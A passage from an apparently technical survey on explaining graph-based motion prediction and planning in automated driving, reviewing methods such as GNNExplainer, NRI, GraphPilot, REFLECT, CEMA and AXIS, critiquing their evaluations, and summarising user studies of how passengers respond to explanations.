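GNNExplainer, the method that Ying and colleagues introduced, takes a finished network and one of its predictions, and looks for a small part of the graph that is enough to produce that prediction. It maximises

MI(Y, S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S),

where Y is the network's prediction, S is the part of the graph that remains, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. This difference, the mutual information, is largest when the network is nearly as sure of its prediction with S as it was with the whole graph. H(Y) is fixed for a finished network, so the task is to make H(Y | S) as small as possible while keeping few edges.

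A graph with 30 edges has over a billion possible subsets, too many to try. Ying and colleagues therefore let edges be partly present. Each edge gets an adjustable number m, which the function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) turns into a strength between 0 and 1, and the program multiplies the edge by that strength. It then minimises a loss of roughly this form:

−log P(y | edges × σ(m)) + λ₁ · (sum of strengths) + λ₂ · (entropy of strengths).

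The first term is large when the weakened graph no longer gives the original prediction y. The second increases with every edge that remains, and the third penalizes strengths near one half. Gradient descent adjusts all the strengths together in small steps. The program then discards the weak edges and presents the rest as the explanation. The program can also learn a mask for the values in the nodes, which might show that a vehicle's speed mattered but its heading did not.

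To test the method, Ying and colleagues planted small patterns in artificial graphs. In one set, they attached 80 "houses" of five nodes to a graph of 300 nodes and trained a network to recognise each node's position in a house. GNNExplainer identified the edges of the patterns 17.1% more accurately than the alternative methods on average, and up to 43.0% more accurately on the hardest set. However, the researchers gave GNNExplainer the size of the correct explanation, which is unknown for a real street scene. The test also assumes that the network used the whole pattern. If the network recognised the roof from two edges, an explanation with only those two would be more faithful but score worse.

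The loss can have several low points, and gradient descent stops at one of them. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the solutions they found were good, but the answer can still vary between runs. For example, with the capped braking score, the loss reaches the same minimum whether the program keeps only the braking car's edge or only the pedestrian's at full strength, because either one holds the score at 1. With random starting values, one run could end with the braking car's edge and the next with the pedestrian's. Each answer correctly identifies an edge that is enough, but an engineer who ran the program once would see only one of them. Repeating the run from different starting values would reveal the disagreement.

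### Fidelity and sparsity

Researchers score such explanations by removing edges and checking whether the prediction changes. Fidelity+ is the share of cases in which it changes when they remove the edges marked as important, so a high value is good. Fidelity− is the share in which it changes when they keep only those edges, so a low value is good. Sparsity is the average share of edges left out of the explanation:

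sparsity = 1 − (edges marked as important / all edges).

Without the sparsity measure, an explanation could do well by marking everything as important. The table applies the three measures to the capped score, which is 1 when all three edges are present.

| Edges marked as important | Score without them | Score with only them | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking car | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
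| Car beside | 1 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| Braking car and pedestrian | 0.2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| All three | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

Fidelity+ alone doesn't distinguish the braking car from the irrelevant car alongside, because removing either one leaves the score unchanged. Fidelity− does distinguish them, because the braking car's edge is enough to produce the full score and the other car's edge is not. Only an explanation that includes both the braking car and the pedestrian does well on both measures without marking every edge, though including two edges lowers its sparsity.

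### Which edges mattered to a traffic predictor

*Towards Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Representations* (Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues, 2022) compared attention with GNNExplainer on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. The network received a map and two seconds of motion, and predicted ten possible trajectories for one vehicle over the next six seconds, each with a probability. Its graph had nodes for vehicles, pedestrians and 20-metre pieces of lane. It linked vehicles to other vehicles and to pedestrians within 20 metres.

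The network computed attention at two levels, one for individual neighbours and one for types of relation, and the researchers combined the two into one score per edge. GNNExplainer was designed for predicting classes, so they replaced its first term with the distance between the trajectory predicted from the full graph and the one predicted from the masked graph. For both methods, they counted an edge as important if it scored at least 0.8.

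| Measure | Attention | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity+ (marked edges removed) | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Fidelity− (only marked edges kept) | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Sparsity (share of edges left out) | 0.64 | 0.81 |

The paper calls the two methods' scores similar. But attention marked about 36% of the edges and GNNExplainer 19%, so removing the edges marked by attention would probably change more predictions even if those edges were no more important. A fair comparison would have each method mark the same number of edges, and would also test edges picked at random.

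The fidelity− values are more worrying. By the paper's own definition, keeping only the marked edges changed the prediction in 96% to 97% of cases, so the explanations almost never contained enough to reproduce it. The paper does not discuss this. It may have reported the share of predictions that stayed the same, in which case the result would be very good. The definition also depends on whether two predictions are equal, and the paper doesn't specify how close two trajectories have to be to count as equal. With a strict rule, removing almost anything would change the prediction.

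Edges from pedestrians to vehicles and edges between vehicles mattered most for the likeliest trajectory. At one junction, edges to pedestrians on the crossing were the most important when the network predicted a right turn, and edges to surrounding cars became more important when it predicted driving straight on. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues consider the overall ranking consistent with what one would expect from a human driver.

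Yet the network predicted almost as accurately without other road users. When the researchers hid all of them, the error of the best of five trajectories rose from 1.27 to 1.38 metres, whereas hiding all the lanes raised it to 2.72 metres. An edge can therefore rank above all others and still make little difference to the prediction's accuracy. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues suggest that a vehicle's past motion and the road layout are usually enough, and that the data contain too few scenes in which interactions are crucial. An average over all scenes can also obscure a few in which one pedestrian made a large difference.

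### Networks that choose the interaction first

Some networks have to name the interactions before they predict any motion. Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems*, introduced such a design, known as NRI. An encoder receives the recorded paths of several objects and assigns each pair an edge type, and a decoder then predicts the motion from those types and the objects' positions and speeds. Nobody labels the edges. Training maximises

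E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

where x stands for the paths and z for the edge types. The first term rewards edge types from which the decoder can predict the paths. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which keeps the encoder's choices q close to a preset expectation p, for example that most pairs do not interact. If the designers reserve one type for "no interaction", the decoder passes no message along those edges.

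The decoder could still learn to ignore the edge types, much as a VLA can ignore its text. An object keeps nearly the same speed over one short time step, whatever forces act on it, so a decoder that simply continues its motion predicts almost as well as one that uses the graph. To discourage this, Kipf and colleagues gave the decoder a separate small network for each edge type and made it predict ten steps ahead before it received the correct positions again.

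In simulations where the true interactions were known, NRI recovered 99.9% of the edges for five objects linked by invisible springs, 82.1% for five charged particles, and 70.8% for ten charged particles. With charged particles, the errors in the graph barely affected the predictions, which were about as accurate as those of a decoder that received the true graph. Distant particles hardly affect each other, so a wrong edge between them changes the predictions very little. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that the inferred graph is right.

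NRI's edge types also have no names. After training, type 1 might mean "follows", "yields to" or some mixture that no driver would recognise. Tang, Srishankar and colleagues (2021), in *Grounded Relational Inference*, gave the types meanings by attaching a reward function to each. In outline, vehicle j receives

rⱼ = r_own(j) + Σᵢ r_type(i, j),

where the first part rewards smooth driving near the speed limit, and each further part depends on the type of the edge from vehicle i. A "follow" edge rewards j for staying in i's lane at a safe distance. A "yield" edge rewards it for leaving a gap for i to merge, and a "cut in" edge for getting in front of i. An edge for no interaction adds nothing. The network learns how strongly drivers seem to weigh each part, and trains a driving policy to maximise the total reward.

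The researchers first tested the system, called GRI, on artificial traffic with three vehicles.

| | Following: correct edges | Following: position error | Lane change: correct edges | Lane change: position error along the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRI | 100% | 0.241 m | 99.95% | 0.529 m |
| NRI | 66.7% | 0.047 m | 55.9% | 0.109 m |

NRI reproduced the motion about five times more accurately than the other system but got the interactions wrong. It gave some pairs the same edge type in both directions, even though only one car was following the other. Anyone who chose between the two systems by position error would have picked the one with the worse explanation.

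The test favoured GRI because the artificial drivers followed the same kinds of reward that Tang and colleagues had built into it. The true interactions in recordings of real traffic are unknown, so the researchers drew graphs they considered plausible. They acknowledge that a score against those graphs measures agreement with their own reading of the scene, and that NRI might have found another sensible reading.

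They also tested more directly whether the edges control the motion, by changing the vehicles' starting conditions. GRI's vehicles still behaved as their edge types required. Vehicles controlled by decoders trained to copy recorded paths did not, even when those decoders had received the correct graph in training. A decoder given the label "yield" can therefore reproduce a recording of a car yielding without having learned to yield.

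However, GRI does not explain why its encoder chooses each edge. The encoder infers the edges from the complete path that GRI then reproduces, so a "yield" edge may record only that one car slowed down while another merged.

### Scenes that cannot occur

Deleting an edge can create a graph unlike any in the training data. The network of Carrasco Limeros and colleagues always links a vehicle to any pedestrian within 20 metres. If a researcher deletes the edge to a pedestrian three metres away, the pedestrian stays in the graph, but the rule for drawing edges could never have produced that graph. A changed prediction may show how the network responds to an impossible graph rather than how much it relied on the pedestrian. The same doubt applies to GNNExplainer's half-strength edges and to camera images where erasing an object leaves a smudge.

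Removing the pedestrian's node as well produces a possible graph, but the scene it describes may not make sense. If a car in the recording had stopped to let the pedestrian cross, it is now waiting at an empty crossing, and the network can still use the stopped car to predict that others will slow down. Setting a value to zero can also mislead the network, because a speed of zero means that a vehicle is standing still. For node values, Ying and colleagues avoid the problem with zeros by filling in values drawn from the data.

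Researchers can also test how a network responds when they change a scene into another plausible one. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues removed the vehicle ahead of the target vehicle and rerouted a bicycle across its path. Eight of the ten predicted trajectories slowed sharply, and the other two turned right. When the vehicle ahead stayed in place, the predictions were less cautious and tended to follow it. In another scene, the researchers placed a stopped vehicle in front of the target. Most predictions then turned right instead of going straight, but two unlikely ones left the road. These tests cover only a few hand-picked cases.

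### Influence in the network and influence on the road

Suppose a self-driving car's network predicts that a car in the next lane will slow down, and an explanation highlights the edge from a pedestrian to that car. A reader could take this to mean that the network used the edge, that the pedestrian influenced the other driver, or that the pedestrian caused the driver to brake, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

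Engineers can test the claim that the network used the edge by rerunning the network with edges removed, alone and in groups, and with the pedestrian moved. They can repeat this as often as they like, and they don't need to know what any driver was thinking.

The network may use an edge between road users who never affected each other. If two cars in neighbouring lanes brake for the same red light, one car's braking helps predict the other's, even if neither driver noticed the other car. Deleting the edge would change the prediction because the network did use it. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues similarly found that the network they studied gave a lot of importance to pedestrians on the pavement who took little part in the traffic. They suspect that the network used these pedestrians to infer where the road ended, because the graph contained only the centre lines of lanes.

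A network can also fail to use an interaction that influenced the driver. If a driver has already begun to brake for a pedestrian, the car's own deceleration is enough to predict that it will keep slowing down, so the network may not use the pedestrian's edge. The small loss of accuracy when Carrasco Limeros and colleagues hid all other road users is therefore not evidence that drivers ignore one another.

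To show that the pedestrian influenced the driver, a researcher needs evidence of what the driver would have done if the pedestrian had been absent or had behaved differently. An experiment in a driving simulator can vary the pedestrian and hold the rest fixed. With recordings alone, researchers have to rely on a model of the driver. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025) infers what each driver seems to have wanted at the time of a decision, then compares the actual scene with a "twin world" to find causal links between road users. The paper tests this method on three datasets of real driving. The recordings never show the twin world, so the result depends on inferring correctly what each driver wanted. Belmecheri and colleagues used human labels of relevant objects, but these show what annotators thought mattered,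 and the driver may have reacted to something else.

Saying that something caused the manoeuvre is a stronger claim than saying it influenced the driver. A driver approaching a red light might brake half a second earlier because a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. The pedestrian influenced the braking, but the driver would have stopped anyway. To establish that the pedestrian caused the stop, an investigator has to show that the driver would have driven on without the pedestrian, or that whatever else would have stopped the car was only a backup. If a pedestrian stepped out just as the car ahead braked, either could have been enough to make the driver brake. Removing one of them in a reconstruction would leave the driver braking, just as a single removal left the capped score at 1. The investigator therefore also has to reconstruct the scene with neither of them and with each one alone.

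## Explanations written from a graph or a log of the scene

Investigators need a record of a scene to reconstruct it, and most people need that record in words. Researchers combine records and sentences in three ways: they write a scene graph as text for a language-based planner, order questions about the scene so that they lead to a trajectory, or write an explanation afterwards from a graph or log.

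### A scene graph in the planner's prompt

*GraphPilot*, from November 2025, adds a scene graph to the navigation instruction that a language-based driving model receives. The full graph has nodes for lanes, roads and junctions, road users (including the car itself), and objects that regulate traffic, such as lights, stop signs and speed limits. Its edges record how close two road users are, which is ahead, which is to the left or right, what lane or road something is in, how lanes connect, and which lane a traffic light controls.

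A program turns the graph's edges into short statements, such as "car_0 in direct front of, left of, near to ego". The researchers also tried JSON and YAML, two standard formats for structured data, and two reduced versions of the graph. The smallest version keeps only road users and the relations between them. As plain text, it takes 69 tokens on average, compared with 2,905 for the full graph in JSON.

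The researchers further trained three released driving models, LMDrive, BEVDriver and SimLingo, with the smallest graph in the prompt. They built the graphs from the simulator's exact data, not from camera images, and left the networks' design and training objectives unchanged. In LMDrive, they trained only the small network that passes image information to the language model.

They then tested whether the models still drove better without a graph. The driving score below is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with each violation. The ranges cover three text formats and two prompt layouts.

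| Model | As released | More training, no graphs | Graphs in training only | Graphs in training and driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 42.9 | 41.5 | 45.5–51.8 | 43.7–48.8 |
| BEVDriver | 44.7 | 48.9 | 42.2–56.1 | 43.8–53.2 |
| SimLingo | 87.4 | 87.4 | 87.9–88.9 | not given |

LMDrive clearly keeps its gain when the graph is removed. Its six versions average 47.4, about six points more than the version trained the same way without graphs. BEVDriver's gain is less clear. Its best version scores 56.1, but its six versions average only 49.5, and three of them did worse than the version without graphs.

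To find out what had helped, the researchers varied the prompt of LMDrive's best version. An empty graph raised the score from 41.5 to 44.1, a list of road users without relations raised it to 46.0, and adding the relations raised it to 51.8. The relations therefore account for a little over half of the gain. That share is uncertain because the score without relations had a standard deviation of 4.3 points over three test runs, and because the researchers had picked the best of six versions for this test.

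They also trained small classifiers to read relations from LMDrive's internal numbers while it drove without a graph. The simplest classifier's accuracy rose from 77.2% to about 78%. For a relation that marks two road users as close to colliding, a larger classifier's accuracy rose from 54.9% to 80.1% after training with JSON graphs, but only to 61.9% after training with plain text. Yet LMDrive drove better after training with plain text, so a relation can be present in a network's internal numbers without much affecting its driving.

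On real drives recorded in the nuScenes dataset, adding graphs to the training of another model, SpaceDrive, lowered its rate of leaving the drivable area by 18% but raised its collision rate by 16%, compared with the same training without graphs.

*GraphPilot* recommends leaving the graph out while driving, which saves time. LMDrive needs about 57 milliseconds per plan without a graph and 85 with the smallest graph as plain text, plus about 40 to build the graph. But leaving it out also means an engineer has no graph to inspect. Keeping the graph in the prompt would provide one, but the planner may not depend on it. *GraphPilot* also tests LMDrive with damaged graphs while driving, in the worst case with up to 60% of nodes and edges deleted and up to 30% of labels falsified. The score was 47.3, compared with 46.9 for intact graphs. The paper presents this as robustness, but it also suggests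 that the model relied little on the graph. An explanation based on that graph could therefore describe the street correctly but reveal little about why the model chose its plan.

The smallest graph also has no traffic lights or lanes, so it can't be used to explain a stop at a red light, even though LMDrive got its best driving scores with it.

### Questions that lead to a trajectory

*DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023) builds a graph whose nodes are question-answer pairs. An edge means that one answer serves as context for the next question. The order runs from perception (what is there?) through prediction (what will it do?) to planning (what could the car safely do?). After planning come a behaviour, which is a coarse label for speed and steering, and then a list of waypoints. Other edges connect questions about different objects, so an answer about a pedestrian can inform what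 the car should do about the vehicle behind the pedestrian.

For the car beside the cone, the perception answer might be that the cone is at the kerb, the prediction answer that it will not move, and the planning answer to keep going. Sima and colleagues' model, DriveLM-Agent, receives each earlier question and answer as text before the next question. It receives all of them when determining the car's behaviour. If the car brakes instead, an engineer can look back through the answers for the first wrong one, such as a perception answer with the cone in the lane.

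People wrote most of the question-answer pairs for 4,871 nuScenes images, which have about 91 pairs each. For the CARLA simulator, a program generated 1.6 million pairs from the simulator's data and the rules that a rule-based driver had triggered.

Sima and colleagues score the stages separately. For perception, prediction and planning, they compare the model's answers with reference answers. SPICE, an automatic metric, measures how similar the texts are in structure, and ChatGPT-3.5 grades the answers for meaning. For behaviour they count correct labels, and for the trajectory they use ADE, FDE and the collision rate.

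The behaviour label is coarse. A program calculates it from the average distance between waypoints, with five classes each for speed and steering. A car that brakes from 10 to 4 metres per second over three seconds covers 4.75, 4.25, 3.75, 3.25, 2.75 and 2.25 metres in successive half-seconds, an average of 3.5 metres. A car at a steady 7 metres per second has the same average and gets the same label, so a model can score full marks for behaviour without distinguishing braking from steady driving.

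None of these scores measures whether one answer affected the next. As with a reasoning trace, the model may rely on the image and not use an earlier answer, and the only way to tell is to edit that answer and check whether the next one changes. Sima and colleagues report that the prediction and planning questions helped the final decision most, which is evidence that those answers are useful on the whole.

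### Narrating a robot's route

A log written by conventional software is a more reliable basis for an explanation, because the software that moves the robot also writes the log. *Verbalization* (Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, 2016) describes a robot at Carnegie Mellon University that accompanies visitors and carries objects between offices. Its route planner produces a list of points where the robot turns, joined by straight lines. The researchers wrote a program that converts this list into English, with three settings that adjust the description for different listeners.

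- Abstraction has four levels: map coordinates; angles, distances and times; left and right turns with straight stretches; and named places such as corridors and kitchens.
- Locality selects the whole route, one building or floor, or the surroundings of a single place.
- Specificity selects an overview of the whole route, a summary for each floor, or a description of every stretch.

In one example, the robot travels from office 3201 on the third floor to office 7416 on the seventh. A researcher asks for a fully detailed description of the whole route, using named places. The program labels the points on the route with places from the map and merges neighbouring points with the same label. This leaves seven segments: the first office, a corridor, the elevator, a bridge, a kitchen, another corridor and the second office. The program then fills a sentence template for each segment and joins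 the sentences. At the most general setting, the program describes the same route in one sentence about its start and end.

The program takes every place name from the map, so it can't mention a place that the map doesn't contain. Its narration can be wrong only if the map or the record of the route is wrong. Rosenthal and colleagues mention an office worker who wants to know why the robot was late, but none of the three settings adds a reason. The narration could report that the elevator took four minutes, but not that the robot had been waiting for someone to press the button. *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience* (Zhu, Perera and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach from routes to a humanoid robot's work in a kitchen.

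### Finding out why a robot failed

*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) used a language model to work out from a log why a robot's task had failed. For example, a robot that has to boil water might fill a pot at the sink, drop it on the way to the stove, and then try to put it on a burner although its gripper is empty.

REFLECT first converts the recording into scene graphs. Software finds the objects in colour and depth images and places them in three dimensions. Fixed rules then determine the relations between the objects. For example, one object counts as inside another if the two are less than 5 centimetres apart and more than half of the first object's points lie within the second. A separate network matches sounds to a list of labels such as "something drops". REFLECT writes a text entry whenever the graph changes, a sound starts or stops, or the robot finishes a step of its plan.

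GPT-4 then receives the observations from the end of each step and answers whether the step succeeded. In the example, it answers no for putting the pot on the burner, at 44 seconds. It then receives all the log entries up to that time. The pot was in the gripper at 34 seconds, but at 36 seconds something dropped and the gripper was empty. GPT-4 concludes that the step failed because the robot had dropped the pot. If every step had succeeded but the water was still cold, GPT-4 would have looked for a mistake in the plan, such as turning on the wrong burner.

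Liu and colleagues tested this on 100 failures they deliberately caused in simulation and 30 with a real robot arm. Human evaluators judged whether each explanation was correct and informative.

| | Faulty execution | Faulty plan |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: correct explanations | 88.4% | 84.2% |
| Simulation: task completed after correction | 79.1% | 80.7% |
| Simulation: task completed after correction, without the explanation | 41.9% | 56.1% |
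| Real arm: correct explanations | 68.8% | 78.6% |
| Real arm: correct explanations without sound | 50.0% | 78.6% |
| Real arm: correct explanations from ordinary image captions | 6.25% | 35.7% |

The human judgments are better evidence here than for driving captions, since the evaluators could compare each explanation with a known failure. The corrections also tested the explanations. When a cup was blocking the coffee machine, the planner with an explanation moved the cup, while the planner without one repeated the original steps. The simulation results are somewhat inflated because the program received the true identity and state of every object. The real-world tests were small. Their percentages imply 16 faulty executions, so the difference that sound made comes from three cases.

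REFLECT explains what went wrong in the world, not how a controller made its decisions. In the real-world tests, a person steered the arm by remote control, so there was no robot policy to explain. The log of the dropped pot doesn't show why the pot slipped. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less effective for failures of low-level control, such as a weak grip, and that it assumes nothing else in the room moves.

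*I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) describes RONAR, a later system that also picks out key events and narrates them as the robot works. The paper compares RONAR with REFLECT on a robot without a microphone, so REFLECT couldn't use sound, one of its main advantages. Robot models that write their reasoning before they act also leave a text record, but that record doesn't come from a separate check of what happened.

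### Why did you change lane?

A log of a drive records what each vehicle did, but not what the self-driving car would have done if another vehicle had behaved differently. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a simulator to obtain this information. Its system, CEMA, explains the choices of IGP2, a planner that predicts where other vehicles are going, simulates several manoeuvres and picks the best.

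In one scene, another car cuts in front of the self-driving car and slows down to turn right. The self-driving car moves to the left lane, and a passenger asks why.

CEMA first rolls the scene back to a time before the lane change, then simulates 100 possible continuations. The other car slows down and turns in some of them and drives on in others. IGP2 makes a new plan in each one, and CEMA records whether IGP2 changed lane. Suppose these were the results (the numbers are invented).

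| | Lane change | No lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Other car slows down | 54 | 6 |
| Other car does not slow down | 4 | 36 |

CEMA fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, and uses its weights to rank the possible causes. With this one feature, the weight would be

w = ln[(54 / 6) / (4 / 36)] = ln 81 ≈ 4.4.

A car in the opposite lane that slowed down equally often with and without a lane change would get a weight of zero. CEMA calculates separate weights for the periods before and after the manoeuvre starts, so it can identify both the cutting in and the later slowing as causes.

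For a reason in terms of the car's own goals, CEMA compares the average rewards with and without the manoeuvre:

difference = E[reward | lane change] − E[reward | no lane change].

The rewards cover travel time, acceleration, collisions and reaching the destination. In this scene, travel time differs most. A program with fixed grammar rules writes the answer that changing lanes will decrease the time to the goal. If the passenger asks why, the next answers are that the other car will be slower, and that it will slow down and turn right.

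IGP2 changes lane when doing so helps, not at random, and this biases the comparison of rewards. Suppose the car needs 15 seconds to reach its goal if it changes lane, 20 if it stays behind a slow car and 14 if it stays behind a fast one. With the counts in the table, the average is 15 seconds with a lane change and about 14.9 without, so the manoeuvre seems to save nothing, though it saves five seconds behind a slow car. When CEMA compares rewards, it reduces this problem by rolling back only to the moment just before the lane change, when the other car is already slowing and its next move is easier to predict.

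Some of CEMA's features can also be effects of the manoeuvre, such as whether the other car is slower than the self-driving car. If the self-driving car stays behind, both end up at the same speed, but if it changes lane, it can keep going faster. The feature would then correlate with lane changes partly because the lane change produced it.

CEMA's answers agreed with expert explanations in four scenes. It still found the main causes when the researchers added vehicles to this scene to make 20, which gave 180 features. The rankings also hardly changed when they made the predictions of other vehicles' behaviour less certain. Gyevnar and colleagues call this robustness to the accuracy of the model, but they changed only how likely each behaviour was and didn't test errors in how the simulated vehicles move or react.

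### Letting a language model choose the simulations

CEMA needs a list of features and a probability for each behaviour. Its successor, AXIS, uses a language model to decide what to simulate. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's four commands: add a vehicle, remove one, make one carry out a different manoeuvre, or look up what a vehicle was doing at a given time. After each simulation, the model receives the result as text and drafts an explanation. It can continue for up to ten rounds, but stopped after about five on average.

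To explain the lane change, the language model DeepSeek-R1 prevented the other car's manoeuvre in one simulation and removed that car in another. The self-driving car stayed in its lane both times. DeepSeek-R1 concluded that the self-driving car had changed lane "exclusively" to avoid the other car. The simulations support the claim that the other car was necessary for the lane change, but not that it was the only reason. A free lane on the left may have been just as necessary, and neither simulation blocked it.

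The researchers tested five language models on ten driving scenes with up to five vehicles. Another language model, Claude 3.5, graded each explanation from 1 to 5 against an expert's. It also used each explanation to pick the car's goal and next action from four options.

| Language model | Correctness, alone | With AXIS | Goal, alone | With AXIS | Next action, alone | With AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
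| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 59% | 73% | 59% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 | 3.18 | 50% | 73% | 59% | 45% |
| Llama 70B | 3.14 | 3.59 | 45% | 64% | 27% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 | 4.23 | 55% | 68% | 59% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 50% | 50% | 59% | 50% |

Correctness improved for every model, but the comparison favours AXIS. For each question, the researchers counted the AXIS draft that Claude had rated highest for correctness and appeal across all rounds, although a passenger would receive the last draft. A model working alone had only one attempt. The best of five drafts would usually score higher than a single one, even if the simulations had added nothing.

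This affects the predictions a little less, since the researchers did not use them to choose drafts. Without any explanation, Claude picked the right goal 56% of the time and the right action 53% of the time. With AXIS, four models' explanations raised the accuracy for goals, but three models' explanations became less useful for predicting the next action. Judging from the percentages, there were only 22 questions, so a nine-point difference amounts to two answers.

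### Checking each word against the record

When an explanation comes with a graph or log, a program can check much of its wording. To check "The car slows down because a cone is blocking the lane and a pedestrian is behind it," the program looks for a cone node, an edge that places the cone in the lane, a pedestrian node and an edge that places the pedestrian behind the cone. If the graph has a cone at the kerb and no pedestrian, the program can reject the sentence before anyone reads it. With AXIS, an engineer can also check whether the language model ran the simulations it cites. If a caption is based only on video, someone has to watch the video to check it.

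When a sentence doesn't match the graph, either one could be wrong. The perception system may have missed a pedestrian, or the graph may have no category for an object in the scene. *GraphPilot*'s description of its nodes doesn't include cones, so a true sentence about a cone could fail a check against the graph.

A sentence can match the graph and still give the wrong reason for an action. The program can check "cone" and "at the kerb" against the graph, but the graph has no edge for "because", so checking the reason requires evidence about the planner.

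CEMA provides such evidence because it reruns IGP2 itself. It can do this because IGP2 plans from the positions and speeds of vehicles, which a simple simulator can reproduce. A planner that uses camera images needs a simulator that also reproduces the images. If the simulator draws the cone and the van but not the shadow, the simulated car may never brake, whatever an engineer removes. If the simulator draws the cone oddly enough to make the planner brake, removing the cone will stop the braking, and the explanation will wrongly give the cone as the cause when the car on the real road braked because of the shadow.

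The results also depend on how the simulated drivers behave. In the AXIS tests, the other vehicles used the same kind of planner as the self-driving car, so they responded to a changed scene as IGP2 would. A human driver might speed up to close a gap that IGP2 would leave open. An engineer can at least check that the simulator reproduces the original decision by rerunning the unchanged scene and seeing whether the car still changes lane.

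## What explanations do for passengers, safety drivers and investigators

A passenger gets an explanation once, in a moving car, and has to decide whether to believe it, while an engineer can test it by rerunning a recorded scene. Experiments with passengers and drivers measure whether people like an explanation, whether it makes them trust the car, whether it helps them predict what the car will do, and whether they intervene in time when the car makes a mistake.

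An explanation can improve one outcome, such as trust, without improving another, such as a passenger's ability to predict the car's behavior. A passenger who reads "the car slows down because there is a cone ahead" may like the explanation and trust the car more. But if a shadow caused the braking, she will wrongly expect a smooth ride on streets without cones. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator experiment by Koo and co-authors in which drivers drove more safely when the car told them both what it was doing and why, but preferred to hear only why. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) compares four earlier driving studies and notes that explanations had not always increased people's trust in automated cars or their preference for them.

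### What passengers want to see

In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) tested explanations in real cars on real roads, using a mixed-reality display. Passengers saw what the car had perceived, where its attention lay, or both, either constantly or only when the traffic was risky. Showing what the car had perceived, without giving any causes, improved passengers' situational awareness (their grasp of what is going on around them) and perceived usability, trust and safety. It did not add mental effort.

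A passenger who sees an outline around the cone knows that the car has detected it, but not that the cone made the car brake. If she was worried that the car might have missed something, she can reasonably trust it somewhat more. But the outline gives her no reason to trust the planner's decisions.

Kim and Kim (2025), two members of the same group, went further in *Human-centric Intelligibility for Automated Vehicles*, a later summary of their road research. They conclude that passengers need to understand what the car is doing rather than why, and that displays of what the car perceives build trust and situational awareness better than attention heat maps do. They used a Wizard-of-Oz set-up, in which a hidden person does part of the work that participants attribute to the machine. Their conclusion is about people who only ride in the car, whereas Koo's participants had to drive, which may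 be why the reason for the car's actions mattered more to them.

Passengers may find predictions harder to use. In the online study in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning*, 216 people watched a recorded drive with graphics on a simulated windshield. They rated graphics showing the car's predictions worse than those showing what it had detected or planned. This is mildly discouraging for graph explanations, which are mostly about how road users will affect one another. But the study didn't test graphs, and a drawing of two or three important edges might get better ratings.

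The timing of an explanation matters as well as its content. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) cites research in which drivers preferred to hear an explanation just before the car acted, and a road study in which passengers wanted explanations in risky traffic but not all the time. In *Explainability in Automated Driving*, Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026) argue that the car should also consider what the person has already seen. Telling a driver that the car is slowing for a pedestrian could prevent a crash if the driver has missed the pedestrian, but only gives the driver more to process if they are already watching. The researchers propose using eye tracking to tell which is the case, but have yet to run their own test with users.

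### A wrong reason from a car that drives correctly

Kaufman and colleagues studied what happens when a car drives well but its explanation is wrong. They showed nine simulated driving scenes online to 232 people in the United States, with a mean age of 23.6. Each participant watched every scene three times, with identical driving but a different explanation each time.

In one scene, the car braked for a pedestrian. The correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version gave the right action but the wrong reason, a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. A third got both wrong, with the car merging right because of a cyclist. The table below shows average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, except in the second row, which shows the share of answers in which people would rather rely on the car than take control.

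| | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

The last row surprised Kaufman and colleagues because people lost confidence in the car's driving even though the driving had not changed. Confidence was a further 0.45 points lower when the car announced an action that would have caused a crash, such as turning into traffic.

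This may have been a sensible reaction. If one perception system feeds both the text and the planner, a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist could make a worse mistake at the next crossing. But the same error isn't evidence about the driving if a separate captioner writes the text, and a passenger can't tell which kind of car she is in. Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators for the explanation and the driving, so that people can judge each one, but they warn that this could mislead passengers when the two systems are connected.

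The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because people who see the same clip three times with conflicting texts can hardly miss the errors. It also measured what people said they would do while watching a 10- to 30-second video, and nobody had to predict the car's next move or take the wheel. Participants' general trust in self-driving cars was about the same afterwards, although they felt they understood the cars' decisions less well.

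### How specific explanations expose perception errors

A company could avoid many visible errors by making its explanations vague. "Vehicle ahead" is true whether the car has correctly recognised a van or mistaken it for a bus. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) tested whether passengers feel safer with vague explanations.

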